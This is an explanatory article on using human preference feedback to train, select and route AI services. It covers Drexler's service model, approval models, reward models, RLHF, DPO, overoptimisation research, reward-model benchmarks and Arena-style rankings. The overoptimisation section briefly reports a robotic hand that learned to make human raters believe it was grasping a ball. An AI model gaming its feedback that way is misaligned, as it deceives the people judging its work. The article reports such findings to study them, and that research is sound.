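# Using human preference feedback to select and shape AI services

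## AI services and the places where human judgement enters

Human preference feedback is information about which outputs of an AI system people judge better or worse. People provide it when they pick the better of two answers to a question, rate a translation three stars out of five, correct a figure in a summary, or stop using an app. Developers use this feedback to train AI systems and to choose among them.

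Many AI products consist of several programs that pass work to one another. An *AI service* is an AI system, or a part of one, that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a page or reviewing code. Several services that work together, sometimes with people among them, form a *system of services*. For example, a student or journalist might ask an AI research assistant whether a four-day school week lowers pupils' test scores. A *router*, the component that decides which service handles a request, sends the question to a search service, which finds documents. A summariser writes a short answer from them, and a fact-checker compares each claim in the answer with the documents and flags unsupported claims. The user then reads the result and likes or dislikes it.

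Likes and dislikes of this sort may not be enough to make the whole assistant do what its users want. Much depends on where in the system the judgement enters and what the developers do with it.

### General capability as a stock of services

The idea that AI might reach very high levels of ability in this piecemeal form owes much to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) disputes the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that plans towards its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. It proposes Comprehensive AI Services, in which general capability belongs to a growing collection of bounded services rather than to any one of them. The collection covers more and more tasks because developing new services is itself one of the services.

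Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, described a service as something a system does for someone in bounded time and with bounded resources. His recurring example is translation. A translator of chemistry textbooks gets better with more knowledge of chemistry, and a translator of novels with more knowledge of human motives, so a superb translation system might hold more knowledge about the world than any person does. It would still take in one text, put out another, and stop. Drexler has no quarrel with agents as such. A self-driving car plans and acts, and he is content to call it an agent, since its task has an end and its resources have a limit. (Whether a whole system of services would be safe is a separate dispute.)

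He argues that the stock of services would keep growing. If advances in AI let machines take over human tasks one after another, machines can also take over AI research and development, which consists of such tasks. As they do, new services arrive faster. This process does not require a system that modifies itself.

Drexler lists eight tasks for the services that develop other services. Four are about finding out what people want: modelling human concerns, interpreting requests, asking for clarification, and assessing feedback from users. The other four are suggesting implementations, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use, and upgrading them.

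Drexler also separates the development of a service from its use. A translation program does not need to learn while a customer is using it. Instead, a development service gathers experience from many running copies, builds a new version, tests it and releases it. Under this arrangement, a user's complaint does not change the copy that provoked it, but if the developers act on the complaint, it changes the next version for everyone.

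A system of AI services must also match requests to services, as the router in the research assistant does on a small scale. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space of many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together, and services as tiles that cover parts of the space. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built yet. A service that builds other services is a very large tile, but it responds slowly.

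Drexler's 2019 report has aged worst in its treatment of specialisation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 critique, complains that the report makes it easy to imagine developers training a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy, though it allows that Drexler may not have meant this. The report left out foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once on a lot of data and then adapt to many uses. Looking back in the same year, Drexler said that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He added that developers still specialise these models, through further training or instructions in the prompt, and that generality makes specialising easier. He also granted that language models had weakened,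 though not destroyed, his argument that a single system with very broad abilities would be needlessly complicated to build.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) still treats general intelligence as a composite. It describes a "patchwork" route in which AI agents with patchy, complementary skills hand parts of a task to one another. Some of the differences between agents come from their scaffolding, the software around a model that controls what it does next. How far the patchwork spreads depends on the cost of deploying agents, and the network stays sparse where that cost remains high.

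With foundation models, feedback on one service can change another. The summariser and the fact-checker in the research assistant may well be the same language model given different instructions, in which case each service is a role rather than a separate program. Training the model further on people's judgements of its summaries may then also change how it checks facts, although no one has requested or judged that change.

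### Approval models

Development includes finding out what people want, and Drexler's main proposal for this is the *approval model*, which learns what people approve and disapprove of, largely from existing records of human life. He takes the idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked that nearly everything written concerns people doing things and other people's opinions of them. News reports, court records, advice columns, sitcoms, tweets, novels and moral philosophy all pair actions with reactions. A learning system can use these pairs as examples without anyone filling in a rating form.

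Drexler suggests a public contest to "fool the AI" to cover situations that seldom come up in life or in novels. Participants invent difficult cases in which the model's predictions of human approval are wrong, and each success becomes a new training example.

In his talk, Drexler described an approval model that would take a description of an action or event and predict whether people would care about it and, if so, whether they would widely agree that it was good, widely agree that it was bad, or be divided. He likens the model to an oracle. A separate planning system does all the planning, asking the model what people would think if a given event happened and taking the answer into account.

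Drexler wants developers to use these predictions as starting assumptions, or *priors*, when they define what a new service should do, and as constraints on its actions and side effects. For example, a user who asks the research assistant about violence in schools is unlikely to specify that the answer should leave out the names of the children involved. An approval model could supply that default from what people have written about newspapers that printed such names. It could also rule out ways of getting the documents, such as breaking into a paid archive.

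An approval model can evaluate only what someone describes to it. Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. The model can therefore flag a bad plan if the planner foresaw its effects, but can miss it if nobody did. He thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also says that any model for broad use must account for differences among people, including in how far they approve of one another's preferences.

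Drexler expects a model to predict whether people care about an action more reliably than whether they would approve of it. He therefore proposes that the system ask a person when concern is likely and approval is uncertain. To take invented figures, suppose the approval model gives a 2 per cent chance that anyone minds if the research assistant reads a public report. It gives a 90 per cent chance that people care whether the assistant writes to the report's author in the user's name, and a 50 per cent chance that they would approve. The assistant then reads the report without asking, but asks before writing to the author. Drexler does not say where to set the thresholds, though he says the system should not ask too often.

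After a service is released, people's answers, criticism and corrections go into the next version. Drexler's argument for this is economic. In a large deployment, one user's correction improves the service for everyone, so each user encounters fewer correctable errors. He also proposes that services learn by watching people work, because a person doing a task reveals something of its purpose as well as the method.

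By 2023 Drexler held that language models already provided approval models, which developers could improve and apply. A system that consulted one would conclude, for instance, that people object to being made happy by forced brain surgery. This is persuasive as a claim about predicting approval. But he attached an important condition to the use of those predictions, which is that the system must at least try to serve people, since otherwise it has no reason to consult the approval model or heed its output. A language model can explain well why a certain answer would mislead a reader and, under other training or instructions, write that answer anyway.

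### People as parts of the system

Vojta Kovarik (2020), in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, extended Drexler's picture to hybrid systems, in which people provide some of the services. He expected even very advanced AI services to stay entangled with human ones, and noted that one can view an organisation or institution as a cluster of services. He and five collaborators had planned to study one technical problem from Drexler's report, but found that they could not yet define the basic concepts. His document also offers a simple abstract model in which each service takes inputs, produces outputs and learns from a loss function, a number that measures how badly it did. The outputs of some services are the inputs of others.

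In the research assistant, a librarian who handles questions the software can't answer is a service in this sense. So is a paid rater who takes two summaries and returns a judgement of which is better. A developer who treats these judgements as a fixed standard of quality will not notice if the rater is tired or working from poor instructions.

Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for an AI alignment newsletter, objected to its definitions. Kovarik had described a task as getting from a starting state to a desired end state. Shah replied that this would make becoming supreme ruler of the world a task, and that a machine that twitches at random would be providing a service. Kovarik accepted the twitching machine as a valid service that nobody would want to pay for. He suggested that the problem was the definition of a service, since a builder can produce a house the client likes either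 by asking routine questions, picking a design and following the steps, or by working as an agent would. Shah still thought that the two definitions together missed what separates a service from an agent.

Shah's larger objection was to Kovarik's list of research questions, which included unemployment, blackmail and system maintenance. Most of these looked to him like parts of one question, how to design a good society that can handle technological development, and he would have taken many of them to economists and political theorists before AI researchers. Michael Dennis, another commenter, answered that this was the main point of the services model. Human society did not work well by default either, he wrote, and AI researchers are needed to find out how AI systems could interact as people do under laws and contracts. Kovarik pointed to items on the list with a technical core, such as stopping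 an error in one service from spreading to the next. Shah conceded that his summary could have suggested there were no technical problems and revised it, but he still thought the questions belonged to many fields.

Preference feedback gives some support to both sides. How to combine the judgements of people who disagree is an old problem in political theory, and the economists Shah mentions have already worked on it. Finding which of four programs caused a bad answer is an engineering problem that rarely arises until someone connects the programs.

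### What feedback is for, and what it records

Developers can use feedback to shape AI services or to select among them. *Shaping* changes how a service behaves. For example, developers can retrain a summariser, or rewrite its instructions, until its summaries suit people better. *Selecting* means choosing which services the system uses, keeps or drops, without changing the services themselves. The same feedback can serve either purpose. If readers prefer summary A to summary B, a developer can use that comparison to train the service that wrote B, or can send the next request to the service that wrote A.

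Selection and shaping fail in different ways. Selection can only pick from the services available, so if every summariser leaves out the caveats, selection cannot restore them. Shaping can produce behaviour that no existing service has, but it can also disrupt behaviour that was fine before. Over time, selection also shapes the market without changing any existing program, because a supplier whose summariser keeps losing will build its next one to resemble the winner.

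Both depend on what "prefer" means, and the word has three senses here. Suppose a father signs up for a recipe app and, when the app asks, ticks "quick, healthy dinners". That is his *stated preference*, what a person says or marks as better when asked. He then watches videos of layer cakes, and the app counts each one as a sign of what he likes. That is his *revealed preference*, what developers infer from behaviour such as clicking, returning or switching. But he got the app because his daughter has just learned she has diabetes, and he wants meals that are safe for her. He doesn't yet know that he needs to count carbohydrates. Once someone explains this, he will want the count on every recipe. That is his *intended preference*, what a person wants from the service and would endorse with relevant information and time to reflect.

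The app has records of the ticked box and the cakes but not of the carbohydrates, and averaging the two records it has would not supply the missing one. The cakes are roughly the kind of case Drexler had in mind in 2019 when he warned of seductive and addictive AI services.

### Points of entry in the research assistant

A person's judgement can reach the research assistant at many points, some of them long before the user types a question.

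| Where the judgement enters | What people do | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Write books, news and court rulings over the years; take part in a contest to fool the approval model | Shapes the defaults of every service |
| Search service | Compare two lists of documents for the same question | Shapes the service, or selects between two of them |
| Summariser | Mark one of two summaries as better | Shapes the service, or selects between two of them |
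| Fact-checker | Mark which of its flags were right | Shapes the service |
| Router | Rate the results of rival services on similar questions | Selects the service for the next question |
| In the middle of a task | Answer when the assistant asks about a doubtful step | Settles that step, and can shape later versions |
| Finished answer | Rate it, correct it or complain | Shapes or selects, once someone knows which part to blame |
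| Over months | Come back or drift away; renew a subscription or cancel it | Selects the whole assistant |

Ratings of the finished answer and records of which users return are easy to collect in bulk, but they are the least detailed kinds of feedback. Suppose an answer on four-day school weeks reports an effect twice as large as the real one. The search service may have found an early, uncorrected draft of the study. The summariser may have confused two figures. The fact-checker may have passed the number because it matched the draft, or the router may have skipped the check to save time. Users see none of this, whether they press thumbs-down or press thumbs-up because they find the answer clear and well written.

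## Training a service with a reward model

A thumbs-down on a finished answer doesn't show the developers of the research assistant which service to change. Suppose they instead collect judgements of the summariser alone, by showing people two summaries of the same documents and asking which is better. Each reply gives them a *preference comparison*, a record that a person judged one output better than another for the same request.

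People cannot judge every summary the service will write, so the developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores any summary by predicting how people would judge it. They then train the service to write summaries that score highly. This changes the kind of summary it writes, so they collect comparisons of the new summaries and repeat the steps. AI researchers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

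In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and five colleagues trained software agents using people's comparisons of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI later applied this procedure to general-purpose language models with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and first trained it on example answers written by people. Labellers then compared the model's outputs on requests from users, and OpenAI used their preferences as the reward for further training. The labellers found the resulting answers more appropriate and more reliable in following explicit constraints.

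### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. To learn from comparisons, it needs a formula that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same request, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

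Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer summary A to summary B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their scores must be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison it computes a loss, a number that is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one:

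loss = ln[1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))]

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard way to fit a reward model. In the example, A wins three comparisons out of four. If the model scores both summaries equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 1.10, the loss falls to 0.56, the lowest possible value. If it scores A higher by 3, the loss rises to 0.80, because the model gives a very low probability to the one comparison that A loses.

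Developers rarely have many judgements of the same pair, so the reward model has to learn from similar cases. For example, if raters prefer summaries that state the size of an effect to otherwise similar summaries about three times in four, the model will tend to score such summaries about 1.10 higher, including those no rater has seen.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves that difference unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine whether A's score should be 1.10 or 6.10. The developers could even add a different constant for each request, since raters only compare outputs for the same request. A high score therefore does not show that a summary is good enough to publish. The reward model will score one summary above the other even if both mislead the reader.

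The formula also assumes that preferences fit on one scale. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C by the same margin, the gaps add up to 2.20, and A should beat C 90 per cent of the time. Real judgements may not follow this pattern, especially when raters disagree about what makes a summary good.

### Training the summariser against the scores

Next, the summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm changes the summariser to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A common algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, which limits how far the summariser can change in one update.

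The reward model has learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary summaries. If the score were the only target, the summariser could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and train the summariser to maximise

average score − β × KL

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the summariser in training writes summary y for request x, and let π₀(y|x) be the same probability for the starting model. KL is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the summaries that the summariser in training writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

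This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in the form

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each request add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write two summaries whose scores differ by 1.10, a β of 1 makes the higher-scoring one three times as likely as the other, which matches the split among raters. A β of 0.1 makes it 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, times as likely. A small penalty thus turns a three-to-one majority among raters into a near-certain choice between the two summaries. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in most of their PPO experiments, though training usually stops well short of the exact solution.

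### Leaving out the reward model, or the retraining

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the service on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the solution above and works backwards, expressing the score through the change in the model's own probabilities:

r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) would be very hard to compute, since it covers every summary the model could write. But it is the same for both summaries in a comparison, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can put what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss:

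loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

Reducing this loss increases the probability of the chosen summary relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning. However, the best model that Malik and colleagues trained with PPO outperformed a comparable DPO model trained on the same preference data. The probabilities of a DPO-trained model still imply a reward score, and *RewardBench* (2024) tested such implicit scores alongside ordinary reward models.

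*Best-of-n selection* uses the reward model without changing the service. For each request, the summariser generates n summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Developers can start using this method as soon as they have a reward model and can stop just as quickly, but the summariser must generate n times as much text for every request.

Best-of-n also moves the outputs away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so large increases in n produce modest drift.

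### Overoptimisation

All these methods rely on an imperfect prediction of what people would judge better. *Overoptimisation* means pushing a learned score so high that the quality it was meant to measure falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how soon this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead.

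This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d standing for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

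- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The number a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast the gain disappears. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and found that it still predicted well for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more drift than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

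Larger proxy reward models overoptimised less and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they started from a higher level, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller models.

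The drift penalty, though popular, had the same effect in these experiments as stopping training early. At any given KL, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on the training settings.

They also suggest that the curve turns down because the answers have become unlike those in the comparisons. Noise in the proxy means that optimisation partly selects answers whose scores are too high by luck, but under simple assumptions this only slows the improvement. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training then produces answers far past the length at which this stops being true. In other experiments, they had seen trained models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

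Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total drift, d, into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k. This is an argument for collecting new comparisons as the service changes, but they did not test the result. They assumed that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be summed.

Later work has kept the main finding and filled in some of what was missing. The 2023 DPO paper left open whether overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. It does: Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, cite work that found the same rise and fall with direct methods. Their own subject is the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

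√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developers allow.

The formula treats the qualities of all possible answers as random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of them can only find the best of those. The expected quality of the best of m draws grows as the square root of ln m. The allowed drift, measured as KL, also limits quality through a square root, and the lower of the two limits applies. Developers should therefore let the allowed KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

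Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so for that model the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

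Read literally, the formula means that increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by about 40 per cent. Doubling that number to 600,000 would add less than 3 per cent.

Neither set of experiments used human judgments as the standard, and the 2026 experiments did not train a language model against the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a gold model cannot show the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. They cited the robotic hand from 2017, which learned to make human raters think it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the raters' judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

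### How accurate reward models are

Benchmarks for reward models usually test whether a model scores a good answer above a bad one. The first widely used one, *RewardBench*, covered chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for training.

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built to replace it, is harder. Its 1,865 requests come mostly from real conversations that other benchmarks had not used. On most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The "focus" category tests whether an answer stays on topic. "Ties" contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a good reward model should score all of these above the wrong answers without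 strongly favouring one. Some of the leading results from 2025 were:

| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72 billion), as judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
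| Claude Opus 4, as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The models in the last three rows are language models that judge the answers in words. All four models were weakest on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", although a short program could check many such instructions without error. Newer models may well score higher.

The importance of these benchmark scores depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. A reward model's average benchmark score predicted its results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The average was a much weaker predictor when the reward model was used to train a service with PPO. Once a reward model scored about 50, higher scores made little difference to the service it trained.

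Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results in PPO when they were built on a different family of language models than the service or trained on a different kind of request. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download that reward model.

A general benchmark may also omit the task in question. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists narrower tests, including one for mathematics and one covering 49 real-world scenarios. Malik and colleagues mention tests for web agents and for answers based on retrieved documents, which are closer to the research assistant's work.

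The table partly supports the idea that reward models make fewer errors when they reason before they judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scores 12 points higher than the best conventional reward model on mathematics, but 18 points lower than that model on focus and 9 points lower on factuality. These are different models with different training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

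Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Unlike a single score, a rubric can be read and corrected by developers. But it may omit a needed criterion or include a bad one, and the judge may misapply a good one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the errors of rubric-based judging on RewardBench 2 and includes a separate category for errors not caused by the rubric, so better rubrics alone would not remove every error.

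### What the comparisons reward

Even a reward model that predicts its raters accurately may reward something the developers never intended. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out which features raters preferred in a dataset of comparisons, without guessing those features in advance. They trained a small neural network to break down the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They also measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

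They applied the method to seven widely used datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features recovered 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over chance. In most datasets, people favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Other preferences depended on where the data came from. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, but paid annotators comparing answers from AI assistants disfavoured them.

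LMArena is a public website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The strongest preference in its data was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained harmful material. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on this data, it picked the right answer on only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, far below chance. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of the worst comparisons raised this to 46.2 per cent without harming the model's other abilities.

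Some preferences are reasonable in their original context but harmful outside it. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Sustainability had little to do with the requests, and the annotators were probably not hostile to it, since three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalise it everywhere, including in an answer to someone who asks how to heat a house with lower emissions. Movva and colleagues note that their method finds correlations and does not establish why people chose as they did, but a reward model can learn a correlation whatever the reason for it.

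### One reward model for all services, or several

The developers of the research assistant can train its services with one shared reward model, build a separate one for each service, or keep several reward models and let a program choose which to use.

Sharing a reward model among services helps most when data is scarce. If developers have 6,000 comparisons divided equally among four services, four separate reward models would get 1,500 each, which is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. A shared model would get all 6,000, well above it. Gao and colleagues' models date from the GPT-3 era, and newer ones may need fewer comparisons. With plenty of data, the advantage shrinks. If Aouad and colleagues' formula applies, a service with 75,000 comparisons of its own has a ceiling only about 6 per cent lower than one with 300,000.

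The pooled comparisons must also be relevant to each service, and some evidence suggests that they often are. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that a small set of basic preferences accounts for much of what people choose across different topics. Malik and colleagues got better average results by combining two collections of comparisons than by using either alone, although one collection was better for factuality and the other for safety.

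A preference that suits one service can damage another. In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, people disliked answers that expressed uncertainty. A fact-checker must often report that the documents do not settle a claim, and a reward model trained on that dataset could penalise it for doing so. A reward model shared between services might learn to score the fact-checker's answers differently if it receives the service's instructions with each request and is trained on enough comparisons of the fact-checker's answers.

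Sharing one reward model across services also spreads its errors. If the model overrates figures stated with confidence, the summariser may learn to state them and the fact-checker may learn to accept them, so the fact-checker would miss the errors that the summariser has learned to make. Separate reward models make this less likely, unless they learn from the same raters and start from the same base model. Each one also fits its service's task better, and a developer can replace it without retraining the other services. However, scores from separate models are not comparable because each model has its own arbitrary zero, so a summary that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a list of search results that scores 2.

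The choice also depends on the underlying models. Malik and colleagues' finding about PPO is a reason to use a reward model from the same line as the service. A single reward model can be from the same line as both the summariser and the fact-checker if they are one language model with different instructions, but probably not if they come from different suppliers.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a router to choose among four small reward models. For each request and pair of candidate answers, the router picks one reward model, whose preference between the answers is then used to train a language model with DPO. They first trained the router on about 50,000 human-labeled comparisons to predict which reward model would judge a given pair correctly. The router keeps updating its estimates during DPO training and sometimes picks a reward model whose estimate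 is uncertain. Only one reward model has to run for each comparison, so this takes less compute than a vote among all four.

The language model that Wu and Lu trained this way did slightly better on all five tests than one trained with any single reward model. On grade-school mathematics, for example, it scored 75.7 per cent, against 74.5 with the best single reward model. It also beat majority voting on every test.

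The gain from routing depends heavily on familiar data. On comparisons like those it had learned from, the router led to the correct choice in 90.3 per cent of cases, against 81.4 per cent for the best single reward model. On unfamiliar comparisons from RewardBench 2, the figures were 87.9 and 87.7 per cent. Both tests left out the pairs that all four reward models got wrong, where no router could help. A new service would bring unfamiliar requests, so its developers would probably need to collect some comparisons for it before routing helped much.

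During DPO training, the router's feedback comes from the DPO loss, not from people. Wu and Lu reward the router when this loss is low, which happens when the language model already leans towards the answer that the reward model chose. The router could therefore come to favour reward models that agree with the language model over those that agree with people. In a replay with human labels this did no visible harm, but the adjustments raised the share of correct choices only from 87.9 to 88.2 per cent. Wu and Lu also trained just one language model at a time, so it remains unclear how well such a router would serve several services at once.

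## Ranking services and routing requests to them

Developers can use a reward model to change the summariser in the research assistant. They could also replace the summariser, since several companies sell language models that summarise documents. To choose among these models, they can consult a ranking built from people's votes, or build a router that picks a model for each request. Both use preference comparisons, but a ranking shows which model people prefer on average, while a router has to predict which one they will prefer for a particular request.

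### From blind votes to a public ranking

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, formerly LMArena, the voting website whose data Movva and colleagues studied. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one or calls a tie, and only then sees which models wrote the answers. Hiding the names stops a famous brand from winning on reputation. Since visitors write their own requests, companies also can't prepare for a fixed list of questions.

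Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. It publishes the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 40 points, a tenth of that, gives odds of 10 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.26 to 1, so the leader should win about 56 per cent of votes, leaving ties aside. Small leads mean very little, and it takes many votes to establish them:

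| Lead in points | Leader's share of votes | Direct votes needed before the lead exceeds the usual 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 40 | 55.7% | about 290 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 191 | 75.0% | about 15 |

Arena can manage with fewer direct votes between two models, because their results against other models count too. It still publishes a margin of error with each score, and models that it cannot tell apart can share a rank. (Where voters disagree with one another, adding a service can even change which of the others comes first.)

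### A score for each request

An overall score averages over whatever visitors asked. Suppose summariser A wins 70 per cent of votes on legal documents, summariser B wins 70 per cent on medical ones, and requests are split evenly between the two kinds. The two services tie overall, so a developer who reads only the ranking cannot tell which is better for either kind of document.

A router that distinguishes medical from legal documents does better than either service alone. Compared with A, it wins 70 per cent of the medical requests, which it sends to B, and breaks even on the legal ones, which it sends to A. Its overall win rate is therefore 60 per cent, a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale, even though the two services have equal scores.

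In section 39 of his 2019 report, Drexler uses his picture of tasks as points in a space to match requests to services. He places services in the same *vector space*, where the position of each task or service is a long list of numbers. A router can then find a service by searching for the request's nearest neighbours, which computers can do quickly even among a great many services. But nearness depends on what a service is for, not on how well it does the job. Two medical summarisers could have nearly the same position even if one of them keeps getting doses wrong.

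Preference comparisons can supply some of the missing information. *RouteLLM* (2024), by Isaac Ong and colleagues, used Arena votes to train routers that chose between GPT-4, then a leading model, and Mixtral, a much cheaper one. One router learned a vector for each model and combined it with the request's vector to predict which model people would prefer. This is close to Drexler's picture, except that votes determine the services' positions in the vector space.

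When its training data also included some judgements from GPT-4, that router kept 95 per cent of GPT-4's performance on a set of conversation questions while sending GPT-4 only 14 per cent of them. But on a multiple-choice exam, the routers trained on Arena votes alone did little better than random routing until the researchers added exam questions to the training data. Wu and Lu's router for reward models was also weak on unfamiliar comparisons.

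In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), Evan Frick and colleagues from the group behind Arena trained a language model to read a request and produce a leaderboard for it, with a Bradley–Terry score for every service. The training resembles that of a reward model, but the model predicts how well each service will do before any of them answers, while a reward model needs a finished answer to score. A router can therefore use the predictions to choose a service and pay for only one answer. Their router reached first place on Arena in January 2025.

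### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of the research assistant wants a summary of six conflicting studies of the four-day school week, and the router can choose among three summarisers. It first predicts how often people would prefer each one's summary of these documents to the Fast summariser's. It then subtracts something for cost and delay:

value = predicted win rate − a × cost − b × delay

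With invented figures, and with the developers charging one percentage point for each cent and a tenth of a point for each second, the choice looks like this:

| Summariser | Predicted win rate against Fast | Cost | Delay | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 1 cent | 3 seconds | 48.7 |
| Standard | 58% | 4 cents | 8 seconds | 53.2 |
| Careful | 64% | 12 cents | 60 seconds | 46.0 |

The router picks Standard. If the user had asked about a one-page press release, the predicted win rates might have been 50, 51 and 52 per cent, and Fast would clearly have been the best choice.

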